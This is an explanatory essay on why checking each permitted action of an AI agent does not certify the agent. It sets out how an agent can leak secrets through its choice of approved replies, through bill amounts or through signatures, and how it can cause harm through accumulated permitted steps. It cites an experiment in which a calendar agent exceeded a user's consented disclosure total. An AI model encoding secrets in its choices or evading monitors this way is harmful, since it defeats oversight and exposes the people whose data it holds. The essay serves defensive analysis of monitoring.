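# Why checking each permitted action does not certify the agent that chooses among them

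## What a check on single actions can and cannot establish

An agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out. Many of today's agents run on language models and use tools to read mail, open web pages, write files and answer customers. Their operators usually constrain them with a per-action check, which looks at one proposed action and allows or blocks it. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this the dominant safeguard for such agents and say it tends to come with the assumption that if every step is approved, so is the whole sequence.

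Checking each action does not certify the agent, which can pass every check and still reveal a secret through its choice among permitted actions, or do harm through a series of individually harmless steps. The problem is older than language models. Butler Lampson posed a version of it in 1973, about a program that must not pass on the data it works with. A per-action check does still guarantee something, and a small invented example can show what.

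### Four harmless replies

A telephone company puts an assistant on its public help forum, where anyone can read the answers. The assistant can open the customer's account, which records a payment status: paid up, late, in dispute, or with a debt collector. The company is cautious. It allows the assistant four replies and no others, and its lawyers have reviewed all four:

- A: "Thank you, we have received your message."
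- B: "A colleague will answer within one working day."
- C: "You may find the answer on our help pages."
- D: "Our Plus plan includes support by telephone."

These replies are the permitted set, the actions the agent may take at a given moment. The per-action check is a filter that compares each message with the list and blocks any that isn't on it. The assistant's policy is how it chooses a reply, given what it knows. (Security writers often use "policy" for a requirement that a system must meet, which is called a "rule" here.) A run is the sequence of actions from the start of a task to its end, here everything the assistant posts in one customer's thread. A monitor watches a run and may stop it. Unlike the filter, a monitor can keep a record of earlier replies.

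Suppose the filter never fails, and the assistant's policy is to send A to customers who have paid up, B to those who are late, C to those in dispute and D to those with a debt collector. Anyone who knows which reply goes with which status can read a stranger's payment status off a public forum. A curious person could work out the pattern from the replies to a few friends whose status they already know. None of the replies mentions money, and a lawyer who rereads the thread will find only sentences that the company approved. The replies are a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

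A correspondence between status and reply could come from an attacker's instructions, or from a habit that the model picked up in training without anyone intending it. Pandey and colleagues make the same point about a scheduling agent, where a per-action check cannot distinguish between a harmless tie-break, a hostile choice and a planted instruction.

### How much a choice can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit on the leak. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among N distinguishable actions can carry at most log₂ N bits, so one reply chosen from four approved pleasantries carries at most 2 bits, enough to tell four payment statuses apart. A series of k replies has N^k possible sequences and can carry at most log₂(N^k) = k log₂ N bits. Ten replies from the list of four can therefore carry up to 20 bits.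 There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such sequences, slightly more than the 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes, so ten replies are enough to encode a customer's six-digit PIN.

An observer cannot exceed this ceiling by asking clever questions. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) proved this for deterministic systems, whose outputs follow entirely from their inputs. The capacity of such a system, meaning the most information the channel can carry, is the logarithm of the number of different outputs the observer could see with the best line of questioning. Mestel also showed that if a deterministic system has finitely many internal states, the leak grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only with the logarithm of that length. The assistant that picks afresh each time belongs to the dangerous, proportional case. If the company instead let it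 begin with reply A and switch only once, to reply B, then ten replies could form only ten sequences (the switch comes after one of the first nine replies, or never), and the ceiling would drop from 20 bits to about 3.3.

N must count every signal the observer can tell apart, so it is easy to underestimate. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) lists six signals through which a web-browsing agent can reveal private information: whether it makes a request at all, which address it chooses, how many requests it makes, their order, their timing and the amount of data transferred. The choice of address offered the best balance of capacity, reliability and effort for the snooper, and a choice among k addresses carries up to log₂ k bits. On the help forum, if readers can tell a quick answer from a slow one, the four possible replies become eight signals, and a series of ten replies carries up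 to 30 bits.

So a per-action check does fix N, the number of different outputs that can get through. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this to limit leaks. It places a fixed filter between the language model and its tools, and takes the logarithm of N as the most the model can leak per request, even if an adversary has written the model's instructions. This limit is useful when the filter allows only four replies, but if it allows free text, or any web address on a large site, N is so big that the limit rules out almost nothing.

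The ceiling is also only a ceiling. What an observer actually learns, on average, is the mutual information between the secret and the choice. Write S for the status and R for the reply. The entropy H(R) measures how unpredictable the reply is to someone who knows nothing about the customer; it is the sum, over the replies, of p log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each. H(R | S) measures how unpredictable the reply remains to someone who already knows the status. The leak is the difference:

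I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

If the four statuses are equally common, five possible policies for the same assistant, all of which pass the same filter, give these values in bits:

| Policy | H(R) | H(R given S) | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick one of the four at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Send D to customers with a debt collector, A to the rest | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Follow the four-way code half the time, pick at random otherwise | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
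| Always follow the four-way code | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Over many customers, the random policy and the four-way code both send each reply a quarter of the time, so counting replies cannot show that the code leaks the whole secret and the random policy leaks none of it. A policy leaks nothing whenever its choice of reply does not depend on the secret, however varied the replies are.

A small average leak can still expose individual customers. Suppose only one customer in a hundred is with a debt collector, and the assistant sends D to exactly those customers. The average leak is only about 0.08 bits, but every one of those customers is exposed. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, raises this objection with two programs that handle a secret 16-bit number. The first publishes the whole number if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise publishes "1". The second always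 publishes the last three bits. By mutual information the second is worse, because it leaks 3 bits and the first leaks about 2.2. But an observer of the first program can name the secret at least one time in eight, compared with one chance in 8,192 for an observer of the second.

Smith's remedy was to measure how much the output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. The ceiling still holds under this measure, since N distinguishable replies can multiply that chance by at most N. A small ceiling thus gives stronger assurance than a small average, which depends on how common each secret is and can hide a few complete disclosures.

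### Noninterference

The strictest rule against such leaks is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computer systems with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's use of certain commands has no effect on what the second group can see. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let w′ be the same sequence with the first group's uses of those commands removed. The system satisfies the rule if, for every w, each member of the second group sees the same output after w as after w′. On the help forum, the first group is the billing staff who record payment statuses, and the second is everyone who reads the forum. The forum must look exactly the same to its readers as it would if the staff had recorded no payment statuses.

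Smith cites a proof that a deterministic program's leak is zero exactly when noninterference holds. An assistant that sometimes picks at random needs a probabilistic version of noninterference, in which the probability of each sequence of visible replies must not depend on the secret.

Real systems often have to break the rule on purpose. A password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password, and an election has to publish the tally. Designers then specify what the system may reveal and require that any two cases that match on that information look the same from outside. If the forum may show that a customer's line is out of order, two customers with broken lines should get the same treatment regardless of what they owe.

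### Properties of one run and properties of many

An enforcer cannot tell from a single run whether an assistant violates noninterference. Suppose a customer's account is with a debt collector and the assistant posts reply D. This is a leak if only debtors get D, but not if every customer with the same question does. The run is identical in both cases, so the enforcer would also need to know what the assistant would have posted had the account's status been different.

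Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyzed monitors that observe the steps of a run so far and halt the program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and operating system access controls do. These monitors have no information about the future or about how the program would have behaved on other inputs. They can therefore enforce a rule only if it judges each run by itself, no continuation of a run can undo a violation, and every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Such rules are called "safety properties", which stipulate that some definite bad thing never happens in any run.

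This class includes rules about single actions, such as "No user opens a file without the right to it", and rules about sequences of actions. Schneider gives the example of a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Sending and reading are each allowed on their own, so a check on each action by itself would miss the violation. A monitor of the whole run catches it, and only has to record whether a read has occurred.

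The secrecy that noninterference demands falls outside the class. Schneider acknowledged that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, for instance by silencing the assistant as soon as it has opened an account, but such a rule also blocks runs that leak nothing. Pandey and colleagues have since proved for AI agents that if a monitor checks single runs and never raises a false alarm, it catches no relational leaks of this kind.

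A relational property can be judged only by comparing two or more runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave the general theory in *Hyperproperties*, whose title is the technical name for a class that includes both relational and single-run properties. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the requirements that need such comparisons.

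Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. The system obeys the rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are always both possible. A narrower version that always outputs the secret bit breaks the rule, even though each of its runs was already possible in the original system.

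If every run in a collection is acceptable on its own, so is every run in a smaller collection drawn from it. For properties of single runs, certifying a permitted set therefore certifies any agent confined to that set. The inference fails for relational properties because the agent's policy narrows the permitted set, and a relational property of the whole set may not hold for part of it. For example, when any customer could receive any of the four replies, the reply reveals nothing about the customer. The assistant turns the list of replies into a code by using only some of the possible pairings of customer and reply.

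Two runs can reveal a violation of noninterference, but some rules need more. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and may output one share at a time. Detecting that it has output all k may require comparing k runs. They also proved that whenever a fixed number of runs is enough to expose a violation, one can run that many copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary single-run property of the combination. Someone who can rerun the agent on altered inputs can therefore test relational properties, whereas a monitor attached to one live conversation has only one run to examine.

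### Three kinds of failure

Permitted actions can go wrong in three ways, which call for different evidence.

An agent's choice among permitted actions can reveal a secret, as on the help forum. Detecting this requires comparing runs in which the secret differs but everything the agent is allowed to reveal stays the same.

Permitted steps may also add up to harm. The phone company's assistant could post "A colleague will answer within one working day" every morning for a month, until the customer's deadline for contesting a bill has passed. No secret is involved, and anyone who reads the single thread from the start can see the fault. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside a related problem, the aggregation problem, in which someone infers unauthorised facts from authorised ones.

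Pandey and colleagues tested how permitted disclosures accumulate when a language model, Qwen3-30B, handles a calendar. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but the user had consented only to a limited total. The agent exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60, no measurable improvement. With a guard that kept a running total, it did so in none of 60, and the guard blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total. The task was synthetic and small, so we can infer little from these rates about agents in general use. But the contrast between the two guards fits Schneider's analysis, in which the harm is a property of a single run and a monitor that remembers the relevant earlier actions can stop it. A memory that resets after each run would not be enough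 if the total builds up over several runs, as with the shares of a split secret.

Finally, selection may influence people. Reply D is a true statement about a product. Suppose the assistant posts it mainly to customers whose messages sound frightened, because they are the most likely to buy. The objection is to who gets the advertisement and how it affects them. Outsiders may learn nothing private from this, and one advertisement per customer is hardly an accumulation. Noninterference is of little help, since an assistant that pressed the Plus plan on every customer alike would leak nothing and could still mislead them all about the help they can get for free. Judging such a case requires a comparison across recipients and some evidence of how the messages affect them.

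### When checking single actions is enough

A per-action check does suffice under certain conditions, though each covers only some of the failures.

If the permitted set contains only one action, N is 1, log₂ 1 is 0, and the agent's choice can carry no information. Silence and delay count as options here, so the assistant must send its one reply every time and on a fixed schedule. The permitted action may vary from case to case, provided that public facts alone determine it. For example, the assistant might have to send reply C to every question about voicemail and reply B to every report of a fault. A check can verify this directly. Pandey and colleagues prove the corresponding result, that when the information an agent may use already fixes what it discloses, the relational requirement is trivially satisfied and monitoring single runs is enough. Having a single option does not prevent harm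 from accumulating, since a message that is harmless once can do damage when it is sent a thousand times.

Another condition is that every combination of permitted actions is harmless. For rules about single runs, this gives a full guarantee, because if no sequence the agent could put together breaks the rule, no policy can break it either, and nobody has to examine how the agent chooses. For rules about secrets and influence, "combination" must also cover every way of pairing actions with customers, including the pairing that works as a code. For the help forum, this would mean either that the accounts hold nothing worth hiding or that the company could accept a leak of k log₂ N bits.

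The remaining condition is that the agent chooses without access to the secret. If the assistant never opens the account, its replies cannot depend on the payment status, so they leak nothing about it, whatever the assistant's policy. This assurance comes from how the company built the system, not from the filter on outgoing replies. The assistant must also have no access to anything that reveals the status indirectly, such as the number of reminder letters on file. Pandey and colleagues mainly argue for comparing runs and for offline audits, but they mention a form of this approach as a way to prevent the leak instead of detecting it, in which the agent generates each disclosure from the authorised information alone. They note that this requires an extra execution and loses whatever use the withheld information would have been. The phone company's assistant, for example, could no longer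 direct a customer with a disputed bill to the help page on disputes unless the customer mentioned the dispute first.

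## A confined program that may send only a bill

A customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a payroll. The program's owner has a right to payment but not to the data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how the customer could stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results as evidence to demand a refund, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

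Computers of the time could already run an untrusted program in what is now called a sandbox and deny it access to anything the customer had not handed over. Lampson's confinement problem is harder because the program needs the customer's secret to do its work, and the sandbox must stop the program from leaking it.

The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical. Programs constantly need the operating system, and innocent-looking requests to it can carry messages. Some systems, for instance, will not open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program can open a particular file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The owner's program reads the signal by trying to write to the file and checking whether it gets an error. Two more files serve as clocks to synchronize the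 two programs.

Lampson therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts, and to untrusted programs if they are also confined. The customer must then rely on the operating system's developers to have found and closed every such path, and Lampson saw no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Even a perfect operating system would have to let the bill through, because the program's owner needs a copy.

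### What the amount can carry

Suppose the customer expects each job to cost about $40 and pays any bill from $39.51 to $40.50 without question. The program can then choose among 100 amounts, so each bill can carry up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The cents can encode any two digits, so five bills are enough to send a nine-digit Social Security number. A clerk who checks the bills one at a time will approve all five, since each is within 1.3 percent of the expected price. A one-megabyte file, however, would take about 1.2 million bills.

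An invoice number, a date and a line describing the work would give the program more to choose from than the amount alone. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Rounding the amount reduces the leak further. If the customer pays only multiples of ten cents, ten plausible amounts remain and the limit falls to 3.3 bits. If the customer pays only whole dollars, only $40 remains, and a bill that always arrives on schedule leaks no information.

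Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and reserved "covert" for channels not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer. Later definitions often include any channel that a program can use to pass on information against the rules.

### Letting the customer write the bill

To reduce the leak to zero, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For the bill, the owner publishes a price list and the customer works out the amount. Lampson admitted that this sounds absurd at first, but pointed out that industrial buyers do the same with purchase orders, which the seller may turn down. The amount may still reveal something, such as how many pages the program processed, but the customer can see what it reveals and decide whether to go ahead. The right to turn down the job also needs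 some care, because a program that can refuse after reading the data can leak information by refusing.

Masking fails when only the program can tell how much work a job took. Lampson's less demanding alternative, for customers who can tolerate some leakage, was to limit the channel's capacity. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, took a similar approach with a language model that routes incident reports, replacing each free-form message with a standard form of the route it named. This changed none of the recipient's decisions and left at most 0.028 bits of information per message about a private yes-or-no fact.

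### Limits in bits per second

The US Department of Defense (1985) included the less demanding remedy in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard first issued in 1983 for grading computer systems that handle classified information. The grades run from D, the lowest, to A1. From grade B2 upward, developers had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read, and measure or estimate the highest rate at which each could leak information. Grade B3 added timing channels, in which one program signals to another by changing how quickly the system responds.

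One chapter of the standard, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, contains the figures that later writers quote:

| Rate | Advice | Leak in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High", and out of place in a system that anyone calls secure | Over 1 megabyte |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Under 11 kilobytes |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should, where possible, be able to record the channel's use | Over 1 kilobyte |

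One hundred bits per second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals. The lower limits were a compromise, because slowing a channel often slows the system for its honest users too. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) says that these limits "are not justified based on any specific policy". Lampson's bill, sent once a month and carrying 6.6 bits, transmits about 0.0000026 bits per second. That is some 39,000 times slower than the slowest channel whose use systems should record under the guideline.

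Some channels could be slowed down with little overhead. Many operating systems number running programs consecutively, so a spy can start two programs and check whether their numbers are adjacent. If they aren't, somebody started another program in between, which can stand for a 1. The National Computer Security Center put the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and noted that random numbering could make it negligible with almost no overhead. Another technique, "fuzzy time", makes the clock readings that programs receive slightly unreliable, and reduced performance by 5 to 6 percent on one system.

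The standard required systems graded B2 or higher to be able to record the events that a storage channel might use, but it did not require anyone to turn the recording on. Even with recording on, an auditor cannot find out what leaked, because honest and dishonest programs use the same operations and a leaker can encrypt the data first. The auditor cannot even distinguish a leak from noise unless the record shows an unbroken string of zeros or ones. The standard asked developers to document the leakage rate of storage channels that auditing could not detect.

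These channels are awkward to exploit, and for years the question of whether anyone had done so went unanswered. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the cryptographer Bob Morris settled it at a workshop by answering only "yes."

### Slow channels and short secrets

How much protection a rate limit gives depends on the secret. The National Computer Security Center compared two cases. In one, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, could release one image about every 200 seconds. In an hour it would release about 18 images, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and the Center considered the threat negligible.

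In the other case, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the rate at which the guideline no longer calls for records, leaks a whole key in under eleven minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would take at least eight hours to leak. Even at that limit, an attacker would have 29 bits of the key after four hours and could use a computer to try all of the roughly 40 billion possible values for the rest.

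Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that a channel can be dangerous even if its long-run rate is zero. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of the clock, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks toward zero as the message grows. But four bits still get through in 15 ticks without error. Moskowitz and Kang proposed that a security standard should also specify what length of message is tolerable, in how much time and with what accuracy.

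### One bit for the most damaging question

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, extends this worry to a billing routine buried in a proprietary program, where the customer can judge only whether an amount is roughly plausible. Masking is then impossible, and the customer has only a limit on the total leak, which is the capacity of one bill times the number of bills.

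Now suppose that the program and its owner are both strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other is likely to do. Even if they have never agreed on a code, they share a lot of general knowledge, which makes some choices stand out to both of them. Game theorists call these choices Schelling points. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city, and have not arranged where, may both try the main railway station.

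A program that handles a loan applicant's file can infer that its owner would most like to know whether the applicant is likely to default. The owner can predict that the program will realize this. They have then agreed on the question without communicating, so the bill only has to carry the answer, perhaps with an odd number of cents for yes and an even number for no. This uses one of the 6.6 bits available. Schroeder de Witt concludes that allowing only a little leakage does not necessarily allow only a little harm, because a strategic sender will use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact.

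Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents built on language models fit this description. Nobody can fully specify what such an agent will do, and outsiders generally cannot predict the conventions it has learned. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites studies in which language models readily settled on the same obvious choice in coordination games. It also cites preliminary work suggesting that agents acting independently do this better when they interact repeatedly and share material. The program and its owner have to settle on the same code as well as the same question, which is probably much harder with a single bill between strangers than with a monthly bill from one copy of a model to another.

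Part of this problem predates AI agents. The encryption keys of 1993 already showed that a slow channel can leak something valuable, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges a body of research that measures leaks by their worth to an adversary. In Lampson's case, a dishonest owner could have written the program to look for one damaging fact and encode it in the cents of the bill. But the owner would have had to choose the fact in advance, whereas an AI agent could choose it after reading the data, including data of a kind its owner never anticipated.

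### When a limit on leakage also limits harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful question.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful question they could settle on.

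All three need qualifying. A simple program does not reason about its owner, but the person who wrote it may have, and the customer would have to rule that out too. Shared knowledge is hard to measure and harder to take away, and Schroeder de Witt admits it is unclear what tools could control it.

A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of entropy, so a channel that carries 0.9 bits per use cannot transmit the answer with complete reliability. It can still get the answer right about 99 times in 100. Protecting the customer therefore requires a capacity close to zero, not just one below the entropy of the answer. For a rare fact, that entropy is already low.

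But reducing capacity works as well as ever when the harm is spread over many bits, as Schroeder de Witt says. A competitor who wants a company's whole customer database gets very little from 6.6 bits a month, however cleverly the program chooses them.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives a precise way to tell these situations apart. It draws on a theorem that extends the limit on guessing a secret in one try to almost any goal an observer might have. If a channel has N distinguishable outputs, seeing one of them can multiply the observer's expected gain by at most N, so one bit can at most double it. This holds whatever the observer knew beforehand and however the observer values different guesses.

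Whether a doubling matters depends on the starting point. Alvim and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one user picked at random. For an attacker who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. For an attacker who needs only one password, from any account, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The ten-bit leak multiplies both attackers' chances by 1,024. A limit on capacity therefore limits harm when the observer starts with almost no chance of success, but it does little when the observer already has an even chance of being right, as with many yes-or-no questions.

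The theorem also assumes that the observer's gain is never negative, which excludes, for example, a blackmailer who would be ruined by making a false accusation. Without the leaked bit, the blackmailer does nothing and gains nothing, so no multiple of that gain measures the bit's value.

Some designers now apply Lampson's less demanding remedy to AI agents. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes the company Enclawed's filter for agents' outgoing messages, which is meant to make it impractical to smuggle out a key, a password or a customer record. The filter first removes obvious hiding places, such as invisible characters and odd spacing, then estimates how many bits each message could still hide and subtracts them from a budget for that destination. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and when it runs out, the filter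 delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Metere does not promise to stop every leak, and accepts that an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

For secrets of that length the approach is sound, if the estimates are right. It offers much less protection to a patient whose secret is a single diagnosis. Even at 0.002 bits per second, the rate the National Computer Security Center thought slow enough for encryption keys, the program can leak a yes or no in a little over eight minutes. A customer with a secret like that has to keep the program from controlling the bill or from reading the diagnosis.

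## A treaty sensor with more than one valid signature

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count American nuclear missiles without learning where they were. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a field of 1,000 silos, some of which would hold Minuteman missiles. Sensors in the silos would report whether a missile was present, and the Americans would have to pass the reports on, much as Lampson's customer had to let the bill through. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons lab, realized that the reports could also carry hidden information.

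Ross Anderson gives the numbers in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo to be sure of success. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send one signed bit, "missile" or "no missile", to Moscow through an American monitoring station. A count above 100 would show that the United States had cheated. But ten more bits would be enough to identify a sensor's silo, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With those bits, an attacker could aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

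Some of the history is uncertain. The cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh, on ScienceBlogs (2018), reports a reader's suspicion that Simmons confused the Minuteman missile with the MX. In Schmeh's retelling, the National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. Anderson reports that a later treaty relied on sampling instead. The Russians could name 20 silos, and the Americans would uncover them for Soviet satellites to photograph.

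### Reports that the host can read but not forge

Because each side expected the other to cheat, the Soviet Union needed proof that a report came from its own sensor, and the United States, as the host country, needed to read the report before forwarding it. A cipher with one shared key cannot meet both needs, because anyone who can read the messages can also forge them. Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the host could receive such a key only after each exchange, and until then would have to trust that the message contained nothing else. Public-key cryptography removes this delay because the sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host reads the message with a different key that cannot be used to forge one.

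The receiver can tell where a message came from because it contains information the receiver expects. In one of Simmons's examples, the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits. A forger who picks 64 bits at random has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance that they will decrypt to a text ending in 16 zeros. The host decrypts the real message, finds what it expected, and concludes that nothing is hidden.

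That conclusion is wrong if each message has two valid encrypted forms. Both decrypt to the same text, so the host approves either, but a receiver who can tell them apart learns one more bit. Doubling the number of valid forms also doubles a forger's chance of success, to one in 32,768. In general, hiding n bits this way reduces protection against forgery by n bits.

Simmons called this a "subliminal channel", because it runs in full view of a host who cannot detect it. He first published it in 1983, as a story about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that their warden reads. According to *Information Hiding*, an annotated bibliography by Anderson and Fabien Petitcolas, Simmons used the story to get around a US government ban on publishing work about hidden messages.

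### A toy example with two signatures

The bibliography also identifies the flaw in the missile plan. If the Soviet designers chose an encryption method invented by Michael Rabin, every report would have two valid forms. The same arithmetic works for a signature, a number that accompanies a message and proves who sent it.

In this toy version, a signature is a whole number from 1 to 10. It is valid if its square, divided by 21, leaves the message as the remainder. Let 4 mean "no missile" and 16 mean "missile":

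| Report | Signature that hides a 0 | Signature that hides a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No missile (4) | 2, because 2² = 4 | 5, because 5² = 25 = 21 + 4 |
| Missile (16) | 4, because 4² = 16 | 10, because 10² = 100 = 84 + 16 |

Anyone can check a signature by squaring it. Producing one for a given message requires the factors of 21, which are 3 and 7. In a real system, the number would have hundreds of digits, and only the Soviet Union would know its factors, so the Americans could check signatures but not make them.

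Suppose a sensor is in silo 613, which is 1001100101 in binary, and the silo holds a missile for the sensor's next ten reports. The sensor signs them 10, 4, 4, 10, 10, 4, 4, 10, 4, 10, using 10 for each 1 and 4 for each 0. Every report is true and every signature is valid, but together the signatures reveal the silo's number. Since silos don't move, the sensor has to reveal that number only once. If Moscow can tell which later reports come from the same sensor, it can match each permitted "missile" or "no missile" report to a location, however often the trucks reshuffle the missiles.

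In the toy version, the Americans would soon notice that the same message had arrived with two different signatures. They could also recover the secret, because the difference between the signatures, 10 − 4 = 6, shares the factor 3 with 21. A real report would include something new each time, such as a number that Moscow supplied with its query, so the Americans would see only one signature for each message and have no second one to compare it with.

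More recent signature schemes leave far more room. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer picks a random number r for each message m and publishes a signature with two parts, x and y. The first part depends on r. The second makes this equation hold, where u is the signer's secret key and p is a public prime number:

m ≡ ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The notation means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p − 1. Simmons pointed out that the signer can use a hidden message in place of r. A receiver who knows u can recover the message by solving the equation for r, and the signature remains valid. One signature can then hide as much information as the open message contains. Knowing u also lets the receiver forge signatures, but that hardly matters when the sensor and the receiver both serve Moscow.

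A receiver without the secret key can still get a few hidden bits. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues explain in *The Newton Channel* (1996) that the signer can keep trying new values of r until ten chosen bits of x match the hidden message. This takes about a thousand tries, so a single signature could identify a silo. The same method could hide a citizen's HIV status or arrest record in the signature on an identity card, where the holder would never see it.

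### Allowing only one signature

The most direct fix is to use a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature. Anderson recommends RSA, a widely used public-key method, in its fully deterministic form. In a modified version of the toy example, signatures run from 0 to 20, and the checker raises them to the fifth power instead of squaring them. The only valid signature for 4 is now 16, since 16⁵ = 1,048,576, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The only valid signature for 16 is 4. Because the sensor has no choice between valid signatures, the signature carries no hidden bits.

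The checker has to enforce this uniqueness. If it also accepted signatures above 20, then 37 (16 + 21) would be valid for 4 as well, and the sensor could again choose between signatures. Some modern forms of RSA add a random number before signing, which also gives the sensor a choice. A rule that a sensor using the squaring scheme must always send the smaller signature would not help. The Americans could not check that the sensor had followed it without finding the other signature, and the two together would give them the secret key.

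Requiring a unique signature also prevents hidden information only in the signature itself. The sensor can still pass information by varying when it sends reports or by failing to send one. Its makers can hide information in the public key when they choose it, though a fixed key can carry only a limited amount, and nothing that the sensor collects later.

### A warden who changes the numbers

In some schemes, a third party can also remove the hidden message by changing the signer's random numbers in transit. The squaring scheme doesn't allow this, because the Americans cannot turn a 2 into a 5 without knowing the factors of 21. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, designed a scheme that does, with the host country as an "active warden".

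In simplified form, the sender proves that it knows a secret number w whose square is a public number v. All the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a large number n whose factors only the sender knows. One round goes as follows:

1. The sender picks a number t and sends t² to the warden. The warden picks a random number t′ and forwards t² × t′².
2. The receiver replies with a random bit.
3. If the bit is 0, the sender answers t. If it is 1, the sender answers t × w. The warden checks the answer, multiplies it by t′ and forwards the result.
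4. The receiver squares what arrives. The square should equal the number from step 1, multiplied by v if the bit was 1.

An impostor who doesn't know w can prepare for only one value of the bit, and so fails half the time. The chance of an impostor passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million. In Desmedt's full version, the secret depends on the message, so the proof authenticates only that message.

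A dishonest sender can still choose t to encode a silo's number. But the receiver sees only t multiplied by the warden's random t′, and that product is equally likely to take any possible value, whatever t was. The warden never learns w, so it cannot forge a message. Desmedt added further steps to stop the receiver from hiding messages to the sender in the supposedly random bits.

This procedure convinces the receiver at the time but leaves no signature that the receiver can show to anyone else. For lasting signatures, Desmedt had the sender and the warden choose the random number together. The sender makes a sealed commitment to its part, the warden then adds its own, and the signature uses the product of the two parts. Desmedt called this version less practical.

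In both versions, a sender can still signal one bit to the receiver by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which makes the warden halt the exchange. Desmedt did not count that bit as subliminal, because the warden sees it too and can punish the sender. The threat of punishment may be enough to deter prisoners or governments, unless the one bit is the whole secret. Desmedt's method also doesn't block timing and other physical signals, which need separate defenses.

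The idea returned after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had intercepted computer hardware on its way to customers and tampered with it. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, proposed a reverse firewall, a machine that sits between a user's computer and the outside world and alters the messages passing through. A good reverse firewall must not disrupt an honest computer, must preserve the security the protocol promises even if the computer is corrupt, and must prevent the computer from leaking anything.

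Their firewall requires little trust, because it holds none of the user's secrets and the protocol has to be secure without it as long as the computer is honest. A user can therefore put several firewalls from different suppliers in a row, and only one of them has to work. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also showed how to convert any protocol into one whose messages a firewall can clean, so that an eavesdropper learns nothing from a corrupt computer.

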